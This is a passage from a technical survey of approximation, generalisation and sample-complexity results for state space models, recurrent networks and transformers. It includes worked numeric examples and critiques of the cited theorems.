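Wang and Xue give a second construction for targets that apply the same rule at all times. It starts from a Volterra series, whose term of order n is a weighted sum of products of n past inputs, with weights h_n(k_1, …, k_n) that depend on the n lags. They approximate h_n by a sum of m products g_1(k_1) ⋯ g_n(k_n), where each factor depends on only one lag. Each factor is an ordinary filter, which an SSM layer can compute, and the network multiplies n filter outputs at each step. For the target x_t x_{t−1}, n is 2 and a single product is enough.

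The width of this network depends on the order of the series, the number of products m and the number of exponentials in each filter. It does not depend explicitly on the sequence length T, but these quantities can grow with T. If the inputs are 1 or −1, the product of the last 1,000 inputs needs a term of order 1,000. The product of the current input and the one 700 steps earlier has order 2, but one of its filters is a delay of 700 steps, which a small linear recurrence cannot approximate well. Wang and Xue give no approximation rate for either construction.

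### Memory still fades exponentially

To measure a network's memory, Wang and Xue switch the input from 0 to 1 at time 0 and record how fast the output is still changing at time t. For a linear model, this speed is the size of the kernel at lag t. They prove that in every stable deep SSM with Lipschitz nonlinearities, this speed falls at least exponentially in t. If the input to a stable linear layer settles exponentially fast, so does the output. A Lipschitz nonlinearity preserves this property, so the property carries through every layer.

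In their lemma about linear layers, the output settles at the same exponential rate as the input, which is too strong. The test input settles at once, but the output of a layer with decay rate w settles only like e^{−wt}. The theorem requires only some positive rate, though, and the slowest layer provides one.

In experiments, the memory of randomly initialised networks decayed exponentially. S4's special initialisation slowed the decay, but it remained exponential. Nonlinearities between layers therefore do not remove the curse of memory. The theorem describes behaviour as time goes to infinity, so it does not conflict with universality over T steps, where a network's decay rate can be far smaller than 1/T.

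### Storing the whole input

Orvieto, De and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections*, use one diagonal linear recurrence and one feedforward network. The recurrence stores the entire input in its state. At every step, the same feedforward network decodes the state and computes the output.

If each input is one number u_k, the state coordinate with eigenvalue λ (the corresponding diagonal entry of the transition matrix) holds

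λ^{k−1} u_1 + λ^{k−2} u_2 + … + λ u_{k−1} + u_k

after k steps. This is a polynomial in λ whose coefficients are the inputs. A state with N distinct eigenvalues therefore holds the values of one polynomial at N points, and k of these values determine its k coefficients. If N is at least the sequence length L, the state determines every input so far, and a matrix that depends only on k and the eigenvalues recovers them.

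Fewer coordinates can be enough when the inputs have structure. If every input sequence is a combination of P fixed sequences, a state of about P coordinates can store it without loss.

Since the decoding matrix changes at every step, the feedforward network needs the step number as an input. Orvieto and colleagues provide it by adding a coordinate with eigenvalue 1 that receives the constant input 1, so its value counts the steps.

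Orvieto and colleagues assume that the target at each step belongs to Barron's class of smooth functions, which excludes most of the targets in the counting argument above unless the constants are enormous. For a single step, a number of neurons proportional to C² r² ‖Ω‖²/ε² suffices, where C measures how quickly the target oscillates, r is the largest size of the state, and ‖Ω‖ is the most the decoding matrix can stretch a vector. Over a whole sequence, the network has to interpolate between L different functions, and the constant replacing C grows in proportion to L. They state a total width of order L/ε², but Barron's theorem squares the constant, so their formulas give order L²/ε².

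### Real and complex eigenvalues

Exact decoding may still be unusable in practice. With three inputs and eigenvalues 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the final state is

s_1 = u_1 + u_2 + u_3
s_2 = 0.81 u_1 + 0.9 u_2 + u_3
s_3 = 0.64 u_1 + 0.8 u_2 + u_3.

The determinant of this system is, up to sign, the product of the differences between the eigenvalues, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002. It is not zero, so the inputs follow exactly:

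u_1 = 50 s_1 − 100 s_2 + 50 s_3
u_2 = −85 s_1 + 180 s_2 − 95 s_3
u_3 = 36 s_1 − 80 s_2 + 45 s_3.

The three sums are so similar that the decoder has to amplify small differences between them. If each state coordinate has an error of 0.01, the decoded u_2 can be wrong by 3.6.

Now replace the eigenvalues with the three cube roots of 1, which are 1, ω = e^{2πi/3} and ω². Multiplying by ω rotates a point in the complex plane by 120 degrees, so three multiplications bring it back to where it started. The determinant is now about 5.2 in size, and decoding is an average of rotated coordinates:

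u_1 = (s_1 + ω s_2 + ω² s_3)/3
u_2 = (s_1 + ω² s_2 + ω s_3)/3
u_3 = (s_1 + s_2 + s_3)/3.

An error of 0.01 in each coordinate now changes each decoded input by at most 0.01. These formulas are a small case of the discrete Fourier transform.

The condition number of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector divided by the least. In the three-step example, it is about 740 for the real eigenvalues and 1 for the cube roots of 1. It grows exponentially with the number of coordinates for real eigenvalues, but it stays at 1 for the Nth roots of 1 with N steps. Orvieto and colleagues' bound on the number of neurons grows with the square of the condition number, because r is proportional to the largest stretch and ‖Ω‖ is one divided by the smallest. In the three-step example, the bound is therefore about 550,000 times larger for the real eigenvalues than for the cube roots of 1.

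With the Nth roots of 1, the state can store only N inputs. In the example, a fourth input would be added to the first with the same rotation, so no decoder could separate them.

Orvieto and colleagues tested how well a recurrence stores its input, using images of handwritten digits read as sequences of 784 pixels. With random complex eigenvalues spread over the whole unit disk, they could reconstruct only the most recent pixels from the final state, but they recovered the whole image when all eigenvalues had magnitude at least 0.99. When they trained the recurrence and a linear decoder together, 256 coordinates gave nearly perfect reconstruction.

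Ran-Milo, Lumbroso and colleagues (2024) prove in *Provable Benefits of Complex Parameterizations for Structured State Space Models* that real SSMs need far more coordinates than complex ones for many targets. Even with enough coordinates, a real SSM typically needs enormous weights, which gradient descent cannot learn in practice. Copying an earlier input is one such target, and the three-step example already has weights of −85, 180 and −95. In their experiments, complex numbers gave ordinary SSMs a large advantage but helped selective ones only on some tasks.

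A trained network does not have to follow the universal construction. Orvieto and colleagues trained a linear recurrence with 128 coordinates and a feedforward network with 256 neurons to imitate a simulated protein-signalling system over 2,048 steps. After training on 10,000 input sequences, the model had a loss of 0.0017 on new sequences, close to its training loss of 0.00166. A recurrence of this size cannot store 2,048 arbitrary numbers, and the learned eigenvalues made the influence of old inputs fade. The inputs were smooth, and the target evidently did not require the whole past, so the model's success depended on structure that the universality theorem does not assume.

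### Selectivity

The recurrence of a selective SSM multiplies the state by functions of the input. Muca Cirone, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Selective State-Space Models*, analyse such models with rough path theory, which studies how systems respond to irregular driving signals. They write the models in continuous time as

dZ_t = Σ_i A_i Z_t dω_i(t) + B dξ(t),

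where Z is the state and ω and ξ are signals computed from the input, called gates. In S4, ω(t) = t, so the state evolves at a fixed speed. In a simplified form of Mamba, the input controls how fast ω advances, and the state stays unchanged whenever ω stops.

With dense matrices A_i, the weight of an input from time s in the output at time t can be any continuous function of the gates' whole path from s to t. If the matrices are diagonal, as in Mamba, the weight can depend only on the gates' net change ω(t) − ω(s), because diagonal matrices commute. The state is then the same whether gate 1 rises before or after gate 2.

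Dense matrices need about N² operations per step, compared with N for diagonal ones. Stacking diagonal layers recovers part of the expressive power lost by not using dense matrices. One layer can capture some interactions between two inputs that depend on their order, and each additional layer extends this to one more input.

Muca Cirone and colleagues tested this on random paths with 100 time steps. The models had to compute an area, which depends on ordered pairs of movements, and a volume, which depends on ordered triples. S5, a non-selective diagonal SSM, learned neither, even with two layers. The theory predicts this because the map between its layers was linear, which made the whole model a linear filter. Mamba struggled with one layer and improved with two.

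Muca Cirone and colleagues also prove that the matrices can be random. Suppose the entries of the A_i, B and the initial state are drawn from Gaussian distributions, and only the output weights are trained. Then for any target in the dense class, the probability that some choice of output weights brings the model within ε of the target tends to 1 as the number of coordinates grows. In Grigoryeva and Ortega's echo state theorem, by contrast, the recurrent weights depend on the target. The random-matrix theorem does not specify how many coordinates a given target requires or how much data is needed to fit the output weights.

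### Depth

Depth also matters for models without nonlinearities. *The Effect of Depth on the Expressivity of Deep Linear State-Space Models* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares l diagonal layers of m coordinates each with a single wider layer. A single layer with lm coordinates can compute every kernel that the deep model can. The deep model can compute every kernel of a single layer with l(m−1) + 1 coordinates, but not always of one with l(m−1) + 2. Ten layers of 11 coordinates are therefore roughly equivalent to one layer with 101 to 110 coordinates.

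This equivalence holds when the weights have no size limit. If the input and output weights of the single layer are at most c, an equivalent model with l layers needs weights no larger than 2c^{2/(l+1)}. For c = 1,000, nine layers reduce the limit to about 8. Bao and colleagues tested deep models on the kernel of a distant echo, which is hard for a shallow linear model. The error fell as they added layers while keeping the equivalent single-layer width fixed.

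*On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, 2026) studies linear RNNs with dense transition matrices. Such a network, with L layers of n coordinates each, can output the input from p steps back if and only if p is at most L(n−1). Copying from 700 steps back takes 701 coordinates in a single layer, whose transition matrix has 491,401 entries. One hundred layers of 8 coordinates can do the same with about 12,700 weights, including those between layers. Diagonal SSMs have only one recurrent weight per coordinate, so this reduction in weights does not carry over to them directly.

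They also show that a single layer whose recurrence multiplies its state by its input can compute some functions, such as those that require tracking a state, that no deep model with nonlinearities only between layers can compute. This is compatible with the universality theorems because it concerns networks of fixed size reading sequences of any length, while the theorems let the network grow with the length.

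Depth improved performance fairly consistently in their experiments on language modelling with a small text collection and on the Long Range Arena. Whether it also saved parameters depended on the task.

### A generalisation bound for stable networks

Rácz, Petreczky and Daróczy (2024), in *Length independent generalization bounds for deep SSM architectures*, bound the gap between training error and true error, using these assumptions:

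- The training set consists of N independent sequences, and the sum of the squared inputs in each sequence is at most K_u².
- Every eigenvalue of every transition matrix is smaller than 1 in size, and a fixed limit applies to the norm of each SSM layer.
- The other weights also have fixed limits, and the loss has a limited slope.

The network averages its outputs over time before a final linear layer. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

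true error − training error ≤ (μ K_u + c) L_ℓ/√N + K_ℓ √(2 log(4/δ)/N).

L_ℓ is the largest slope of the loss and K_ℓ its largest value. μ is an upper limit on how much the whole network can amplify its input, and c comes mainly from constant terms in the nonlinear parts. The length T does not appear.

The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how strongly, on average, the best member of a class can correlate with random signs attached to the training examples. A class that can fit random labels, like the image networks of Zhang and colleagues, has high complexity. Rácz and colleagues show that each part of the network multiplies the complexity by a limited factor and may add a term of order 1/√N. For an SSM layer the factor is its norm, and averaging over time never increases the complexity. The product of the factors for all the layers is μ.

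The norm of an SSM layer can become large as the eigenvalues approach the unit circle. Suppose that a transition matrix stretches no vector by more than a factor β < 1, and that the input and output matrices have norm 1. Then the first SSM layer contributes a factor of at most 1/√(1 − β²) and each later one a factor of at most 1/(1 − β). With one output per layer, no residual connections and every other constant equal to 1 except c, which is 0, the first term of the bound falls below 0.1 after this many training sequences:

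| β | One SSM layer | Four SSM layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 530 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 0.99 | about 5,000 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.999 | about 50,000 | 5 × 10²² |

The table assumes K_u = 1. If every input has size about 1, as in the earlier filter example, K_u is √T and every number in the table grows by a factor of T. The bound is therefore independent of length only if the total energy of the sequence is also independent of length.

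In the 2025 journal version, Rácz and colleagues describe the bound as applying to non-selective architectures, so it does not cover Mamba. Others have removed the dependence on sequence length for RNNs by using the PAC-Bayes method, which bounds the average error of a network drawn at random from a learned distribution. *Length Independent PAC-Bayes Bounds for Simple RNNs* does this for simple RNNs. *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Dynamical Systems including Stable RNNs*, by Eringis, Leth and colleagues, proves a bound for a class of nonlinear systems under stability constraints.

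### Does the bound cover the universal networks?

It does not cover the original network of Orvieto and colleagues. The bound requires every eigenvalue to have absolute value less than 1, but the step counter has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and the network's other roots of unity also have absolute value 1.

Shrinking the eigenvalues slightly makes the network stable. Multiplying the 1,000th roots of 1 by 0.999 raises the condition number for 1,000 steps only from 1 to about 2.7. A counter with eigenvalue 0.999 approaches a limit of 1,000 but still has a different value at every step, so the feedforward network can read the step from it. But for the condition number to stay this low on longer sequences, the distance from the unit circle has to shrink like 1/L, and the factor 1/(1 − β²) then grows like L/2. The counter also needs an input of 1 at every step, so K_u is at least √L. The number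 of training sequences that the bound requires therefore still grows with the length.

In Wang and Xue's five-layer network, the layers that apply φ and Φ have zero transition matrices, which are as stable as possible. The filter between them is stable if all its decay rates are positive. But the proof does not bound the filter's output weights or the weights that approximate φ and Φ, and these may have to grow as the tolerance shrinks.

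As with the echo state networks of Gonon and colleagues, no class that the bound covers is universal. Once the learner has fixed the limits, there is a number M such that every network in the class changes its output by at most M times the change in its input, so none can approximate a target with slope 2M arbitrarily well.

A learner could relax the limits slowly as N grows. But calculating how fast the total error then falls requires knowing how the approximation error depends on the limits, and neither universality proof gives this dependence.

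## A proved learning rate for recurrent networks in regression

In *Approximation Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks with Application to Regression*, Jiao, Wang and Yan (2024) show how the approximation error of deep recurrent networks depends on limits on their width and depth. They bound both the approximation error and the capacity in terms of network size, then choose the size that balances the two. This gives a rate at which the squared error falls as the amount of data grows, and no method can beat that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

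### Smooth functions of the past

The learner observes noisy outputs and one sequence of n inputs, each made of d_x numbers between 0 and 1. Each output depends on the N most recent inputs through an unknown function f*, so f* takes D = d_x N numbers. For each prediction, the network starts from a state of zero and reads a window of N inputs. Each window in the sequence gives one training example, and neighbouring windows overlap.

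The function f* belongs to a Hölder class, a set of functions with a given smoothness β. If β is at most 1, moving the input by a distance δ changes the output by at most Kδ^β, where K is a fixed constant, so β = 1 limits the slope of f*. For larger β, f* must also have bounded derivatives up to some order, and the highest of these must change gradually. For example, β = 2 limits the slope of the first derivatives.

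This class includes the leaky average and the targets in the earlier counting argument, which have a separate bump or dip in each small cube of the input space.

### Approximation by a recurrent network

The networks have several recurrent layers, each with the update y_t = σ(A y_{t−1} + B x_t + c), where σ is the rectified linear unit. For all large enough whole numbers I and J, some network with a width of order J log J and a depth of order I log I stays within order

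(JI)^(−2β/(d_x t))

of its target at step t, for every t from 1 to N. The target at step t can be any Hölder function of the first t inputs, and the targets at different steps need not be related. At the last step, the exponent is −2β/D.

The proof starts from a known bound of this form for feedforward networks and converts those networks into recurrent ones. The first layer of a feedforward network needs weighted sums of all the inputs, but a recurrent network receives the inputs one at a time. Jiao and colleagues compute the sums with a stack of running totals. For two inputs, the totals are

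s_t = s_{t−1} + b_1 x_t,  r_t = r_{t−1} + s_t + b_2 x_t,

and after two steps r_2 = (2b_1 + b_2) x_1 + (b_1 + b_2) x_2. Setting b_1 = 1 and b_2 = −1 gives r_2 = x_1, and other choices give every other weighted sum. In general, N layers can produce any weighted sum of N inputs. The remaining layers of the feedforward network then run at each step without using their recurrent weights.

The weights in this construction can be too large for 32-bit floating point. Picking out the 51st of 100 inputs requires a weight above 10⁵⁷, and the largest 32-bit number is about 3 × 10³⁸.

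To approximate all N targets at once, the proof builds a separate network for each step. It multiplies each network's output by a signal that is 1 at that step and 0 at all others, then adds the results. The combined network is therefore N feedforward networks and a clock that selects one output at each step, and it never applies one rule repeatedly. The formula for its size also has large constants. With β = 1 and ten inputs of one number each, it gives a width of 1.7 trillion for the smallest network the theorem covers.

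### Balancing approximation against capacity

The capacity bound uses the opposite conversion, from recurrent to feedforward networks. Unrolling a recurrent network of width W and depth L over N steps gives a feedforward network of width (2N − 1)W and depth NL. The recurrent networks therefore belong to a class of feedforward networks whose capacity is known. The logarithm of their covering number is at most of order W²L², up to logarithms and constants that depend on N. Since W is roughly J and L is roughly I, this bound is about (JI)².

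Let m = JI. The squared approximation error is of order m^(−4β/D), and the estimation error is of order m²/n. With β = 1, D = 10 and a million observations, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms are:

| m | Approximation, m^(−0.4) | Estimation, m²/n | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.0001 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 316 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

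A small network cannot represent the target well enough, and a large one fits the noise. Setting the two terms equal gives m = n^(D/(2D+4β)), and the total is then of order

n^(−2β/(D+2β)),

times (log n)⁶. The best m is slightly smaller, but the total at the balancing point is at most twice the minimum.

The theorem prescribes a network size for each n, whereas universality allows any size. The prescribed size depends on β, which a learner usually does not know. The theorem needs no limit on the weights, because the capacity bound counts only neurons and layers. Only the product JI matters for the rate, so the network can be wide and shallow or narrow and deep.

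### Dependent data

The rate holds when the inputs are independent or when the dependence between them fades exponentially. The measure of dependence is the β-mixing coefficient, whose β is unrelated to smoothness. At gap k, it is the average amount by which knowledge of the past can change the probability of an event k or more steps later. The proof, like that of Gonon and colleagues, cuts the sequence into blocks and keeps only those far enough apart to be nearly independent. When the coefficient falls exponentially, a gap equal to a power of log n is enough, so only the logarithmic factor in the bound changes.

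If the mixing coefficient falls only like 1/k^r, the gaps must grow like a power of n, and the proved rate becomes n^(−2rβ/((r+1)D+(2r+4)β)). At this rate, with r = 1, β = 1 and D = 10, halving the squared error takes about 8,000 times as much data, compared with 64 times as much under exponential mixing. Jiao and colleagues consider this rate suboptimal.

### Why no method has a better rate

Stone proved in 1982 that n^(−2β/(D+2β)) is the minimax rate for independent examples. The case β = 1, D = 10, with a million examples and noise of variance 1, illustrates why. If the input space is divided into 100,000 cells with sides of about 0.32, each cell contains about ten examples. A target can then have either a bump or a dip in each cell, about as high as the cell is wide.

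The average of ten noisy outputs has a standard deviation of 0.32, which is as large as the bump. Any method will therefore often mistake a bump for a dip, and each mistake produces a squared error of about 0.32², or 0.1. This matches the upper bound in the table. Independent data also satisfy the exponential mixing condition, so the worst case under that condition is at least as hard.

### Longer sequences

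When each input is one number, D = N, and halving the squared error takes 2^((N+2β)/(2β)) times more data, ignoring logarithms:

| Sequence length N | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 64 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 64 |
| 1,000 | 7 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

At N = 100, splitting each input's range in half gives about 10³⁰ cells. Nearly all contain no examples, and a limit on the slope does little to constrain the function in a cell far from any example. Although the guarantee is optimal for this class of functions, the class is too broad for it to be useful on long sequences.

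Some functions in the class can be much easier to learn. A linear filter over 1,000 bounded inputs is in the class, and least squares halves its excess error with about twice the data. A linear filter is smooth to every order, so the theorem also applies with a larger β. With β = 100, the rate improves to n^(−1/6), but the constant in the approximation bound contains a factor of 1,000¹⁵⁰.

The logarithms also weaken the bound. Even at N = 10 with β = 1, the expression n^(−1/6)(log n)⁶ falls below 1 only after about 10⁸² observations. The theorem therefore describes how the error eventually falls, but it does not help in choosing the size of a data set.

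Another kind of guarantee depends on how large a network a particular target needs. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer feedforward classifiers whose weights lie between −1 and 1. If a network of width W_0 classifies every input correctly by a fixed margin, then on the order of W_0² training examples are enough to ensure that every wide enough network that minimises the training loss is accurate. For some distributions, at least on the order of W_0 examples are necessary. Universal approximation guarantees that W_0 is finite whenever the two classes are a positive distance apart, but W_0 may be very large.

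### Feedforward networks and transformers

The theorem of Jiao and colleagues cannot show an advantage for recurrent networks over feedforward ones. Its approximation and capacity bounds both come from feedforward networks, which reach the same minimax rate. Converting in either direction between the two kinds of network changes the size by factors that depend on N but not on n, so the exponent stays the same. Recurrence could improve only the constants, and the proof discards any such improvement because the unrolled feedforward class allows different weights at every step.

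Lai and Sun (2026) prove in *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression* that transformers also reach the rate for the same kind of target. In their construction, the number of attention weights stays fixed as the amount of data grows, while the feedforward part gets larger. The attention layers collect the inputs, as the running totals do in the recurrent network, and the feedforward layers approximate the target.

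Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2025) had earlier proved a slower rate of n^(−β/(β+D)) for transformers, for β up to 1, in *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression*. With β = 1 and D = 10, halving the error would take 2,048 times as much data under this bound, compared with 64 times under the recurrent-network bound. The difference came from the proofs, so the rates published in 2025 did not show that recurrent networks learn from less data.

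### Targets generated by a small recurrence

Smoothness alone says nothing about how a target uses its past. Kohler and Krzyżak (2020), in *On the rate of convergence of a deep recurrent neural network estimate*, add the assumption that a recurrence with a single state coordinate generates the target:

s_t = H(x_t, s_{t−1}),  y_t = G(x_t, s_{t−1}) + noise.

The recurrence starts from zero and runs over the last k inputs, which are independent of each other. H and G are smooth functions of d + 1 numbers, namely the d coordinates of the input and the state. If both have smoothness p, the excess squared error of the best-fitting recurrent network is at most of order

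n^(−2p/(2p+d+1)),

up to logarithms. With p = 1 and d = 1, this is n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes four times more data whether k is 10 or 100. The network approximates H once and reuses it at every step, which is why k does not appear in the exponent. The exponent is also the best possible. H can simply store one coordinate of the previous input, and G is then an arbitrary smooth function of d + 1 numbers.

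The constant can still depend strongly on k, because errors in H accumulate as in the earlier analysis of dynamical systems. If H can amplify a change in the state by a factor of 1.1 at each step, the accumulated error after 100 steps can be about 138,000 times the error of a single step. The smoothness of G also limits what the state can usefully store. Pushing a bit onto a Siegelmann–Sontag stack is a smooth update of one number, so H could store the whole past in the state this way. But reading the tenth bit from the top would require G to have a slope of about a million.

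Feedforward networks reach the same exponent. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer, 2026) reviews results in which the rate for a composition of smooth functions depends only on the largest number of variables that any of the functions takes. Unrolling the recurrence gives a composition of functions of d + 1 variables. Sharing weights improves the constant, since the capacity bound of Kohler and Krzyżak grows like k, while the same calculation for k separately trained copies of H gives k².

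Recurrence has a clearer advantage over regression on a fixed list of past values. In the series y_t = e_t + 0.9 e_{t−1}, the e_t are independent random shocks, and the best forecast of the next value is 0.9 e_t. A recurrence can compute each shock from the one before it, since e_t = y_t − 0.9 e_{t−1}, so it needs to store only one number. The same forecast written in terms of past values needs more than 40 of them before the remaining weights fall below 0.01. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear Time Series* (2026) analyses a broad nonlinear family of such series. When past observations determine the shocks, recurrent networks have a faster proved learning rate than nonparametric regression on long lists of lags.

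### Targets with a few important tokens

In other problems, the output depends on only a few tokens, whose positions change from one input to the next. *State Space Models Are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (Nishikawa and Suzuki, 2024) studies such targets. An unknown smooth function assigns each token in a window of length V an importance score based on that token and the ones before it. The target sorts the tokens by score and applies a second smooth function to the sorted list. For example, the target might depend mainly on the few highest readings in a long record, wherever they occur.

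The second function may be less smooth in the top-ranked tokens and must become rapidly smoother further down the list, so low-ranked tokens have little effect. If a_i is its smoothness in the ith most important coordinate, the effective smoothness is

a† = 1/(1/a_1 + 1/a_2 + 1/a_3 + …)

in one of the two cases they consider. The squared error of the best-fitting network falls like n^(−2a†/(2a†+1)), up to logarithms. If D coordinates all have smoothness β and the others have no effect, a† is β/D and the formula gives the Hölder rate again. If a_i = i², a† is about 0.61 and the rate is about n^(−0.55), so halving the error takes about 3.5 times more data for any window length.

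The model alternates non-selective SSM layers with feedforward layers. An SSM layer is a fixed filter, so it cannot select important tokens by itself. The feedforward layer before it can transform each token according to its content, and the one after it can process the sums the filter produces.

Takakura and Suzuki had proved the same rate for transformers in 2023, so the two architectures have matching guarantees on this class. The theorem does not cover Mamba. It also excludes targets in which a query at the end determines which token matters, because a token's score cannot depend on later tokens. Proved lower bounds exist on the memory a recurrent model needs for that kind of lookup.

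The bound again contains a large logarithmic factor, (log V)¹³, so increasing the window V from 100 tokens to a million multiplies that factor by about 1.6 million. The class also requires the importance scores to be well separated, which rules out near-ties.

Nishikawa and Suzuki tested whether important tokens are sparse in practice, using Hyena, a convolutional sequence model, to classify DNA sequences. The model still classified one sequence correctly after they masked most of its tokens, starting with the least important. Masking the same positions in other sequences lowered accuracy, so the important positions differed between sequences. These results support the assumption for one task.

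Each of the three theorems limits the network's size as a function of n. They differ in what they assume about the target:

| Assumption about the target | Squared error | More data to halve it, length 10 | More data to halve it, length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited slope in all N inputs | n^(−2/(N+2)) | 64 times | 2 × 10¹⁵ times |
| Smooth recurrence with one state coordinate, one number per input | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 4 times |
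| Few important tokens, with a_i = i² | n^(−0.55) | 3.5 times | 3.5 times |

### Exact minimisation

All three theorems concern the network with the lowest training error among all networks of the prescribed size. Kohler and colleagues point out that nobody can compute such a network in applications, so the theorems leave out the optimisation error.

Kohler and colleagues prove a rate for gradient descent, but only for feedforward networks. If the data are exponentially mixing and the target has smoothness p in d variables, the squared error is at most of order n^(−2p/(2p+d)+ε) for every ε > 0, which is almost the minimax rate. Their network consists of many small parallel subnetworks, whose inner weights start at random values and whose output weights start at zero. The number of subnetworks is polynomial in n, but the degree is above three million for p = 1 and d = 10.

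Some targets are built by composing simpler functions, as in a small recurrence. According to Kohler and colleagues, it is unknown whether gradient descent can reach the faster rates for these targets without the network or the number of training steps growing exponentially with n.

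## Looking up a token in a long sequence

Nishikawa and Suzuki proved a rate for SSMs on token selection, but it does not cover targets in which a query determines which token matters. *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) studies a task of this kind, in which the input specifies which tokens matter. It compares how many examples transformers, feedforward networks and recurrent networks need to learn the task.

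### Sparse token regression

The input is a sequence of N tokens. Token i consists of a vector x_i of d numbers and a list t_i of q positions in the sequence. The correct output at position i is g applied to the vectors at the q listed positions. The function g is unknown, but it is the same at every position and in every sequence. For example, let q = 2 and d = 1, and let g add its two inputs:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
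|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Listed positions | 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Correct output | 9 | 3 | 15 | 8 |

In the simple version of the task, all positions in a sequence share the same list. If that list is 2, 4, every output is 15. The list still changes from one sequence to the next, so a network cannot learn fixed positions.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues assume that a two-layer network of moderate size can approximate g, so most of the difficulty lies in finding the listed tokens. Their results on the number of examples are:

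| Network | Simple task | General task |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with q attention heads | almost independent of N | almost independent of N |
| Recurrent network | almost independent of N | at least N^c, for some constant c > 0 |
| Feedforward network | at least proportional to Nd | at least proportional to Nd |

### Lookup by attention

At each position, an attention head scores every token in the sequence. It divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. It then outputs the weighted average of the tokens.

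To make a head point at a listed token, the proof gives each position a code, a vector of length 1 with about log N coordinates. With random codes of this size, the inner product of any two is at most 1/2. Each head compares the code of one listed position with the codes of all positions. If the listed token has score s, every other token has a score of at most s/2, so the total attention on the other tokens is at most Ne^(−s/2). Keeping this below 1% requires a score of about 23 for a thousand tokens and 37 for a million. The size of the attention parameters therefore needs to grow only like log N.

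With q heads, the transformer retrieves all q listed tokens, and a small feedforward network then computes g. The transformer with the lowest training error under a limit on its weights has a squared error of at most the error of approximating g plus a term that falls like 1/√n. This term depends on the sequence length only through logarithms.

The proof assumes that the input includes the codes of the listed positions. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues expect that earlier layers would learn useful codes in practice. To keep the comparison fair, they prove lower bounds that hold however the other networks process the lists.

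A transformer with fewer than q heads may fail no matter how much data it has. When g is the sum of the squared lengths of the listed vectors, suitably centred and scaled, the error with H heads is at least 1 − (q + d)H/(qd). For q = 10 and d = 100, this bound is 0.89 with one head and 0.45 with five. The number of heads needed depends on g. If g is a plain average, a single head with suitable codes can attend to all the listed tokens at once.

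### Feedforward networks

The feedforward lower bound already holds for the simple task with q = 1. The entries of the input vectors are independent standard Gaussians, and the output is u·x_t, where t is a random position and u is an unknown unit vector. A predictor that always outputs 0 has an error of 1.

The network joins all the tokens into one vector of Nd numbers, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, and passes the result to later layers of any kind and width. Training either reaches a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty on the squared weights, or finds the smallest W that fits the data.

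With the penalty, the argument is short. The gradient of the training loss with respect to a row of W is a weighted sum of the n training inputs. At a stationary point, this gradient cancels the gradient of the penalty, which is proportional to the row itself. Each row is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs, and all the rows lie in a space of at most n dimensions. The network cannot respond to any part of a new input outside that space. Since u could point in any direction and t could be any position, the worst-case error over u is at least

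1 − n/(Nd).

For N = 100 and d = 10, the input has 1,000 dimensions, so the error is at least 0.5 with 500 examples. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes at least 900 examples, or at least 90,000 when N = 10,000, even though the target has only ten unknown numbers. The bound does not cover a network whose first layer applies the same weights to every token, or a learner that uses a different kind of penalty.

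### A recurrent network on the simple task

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues use bidirectional RNNs, which read the sequence once from left to right and once from right to left. The output at each position depends on the hidden states from both passes and on the current token.

On the simple task, every token contains the list, so the network can check whether the current position is on it and add the token's vector to its state only if it is. The state needs room for only q vectors, however long the sequence is. The proved bound on the error again falls like 1/√n, multiplied by an unspecified polynomial in d, q, the size of the network for g, and log N.

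The theorem also limits how much errors in the state can grow. Each step adds a correction to the state, and the slope of this correction with respect to the state is at most 1/N. Over N steps, an error can therefore grow by a factor of at most (1 + 1/N)^N, which is less than 2.72. Without such a limit, current proof techniques give sample bounds that grow in proportion to N.

### The state has to hold the sequence

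On the general task, the network sees the list for position j only when it reaches position j. Both states are already complete by then, so together they must contain enough information to answer any list.

Suppose a recurrent network reads N bits and then a position p, and must output the bit at p. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, prove that its state must contain at least N bits. The same task also limits recurrent simulations of Turing machines. For the proof, suppose Alice runs the network on the N bits and sends its state to Bob. Bob can continue from that state with p = 1, then start again from the same state with p = 2, and so on, until he has recovered every bit, so the state must contain at least N bits. If each coordinate has b bits, the width is at least N/b, which is 31,250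 for a million input bits and 32-bit coordinates.

A one-layer transformer can do the same task with a width of order log N. It needs fewer weights but no less memory, because it keeps a vector for each of the N symbols. However, Bhattamishra and colleagues also show that a recurrent network of constant size can check whether brackets match when nesting depth is limited, while a one-layer transformer must grow in proportion to the input length.

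Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues extend the lookup argument to real numbers and to the size of the weights:

1. Fix a position j and a pair of states, and let the listed position run over all the others. The network's outputs form a list of N − 1 numbers. In an accurate network, this list is close to the true values u·x_k.
2. Draw exponentially many random sequences. With high probability, any two of their lists of true values are a distance of order √N apart. The network's lists for most of these sequences must then be far apart too.
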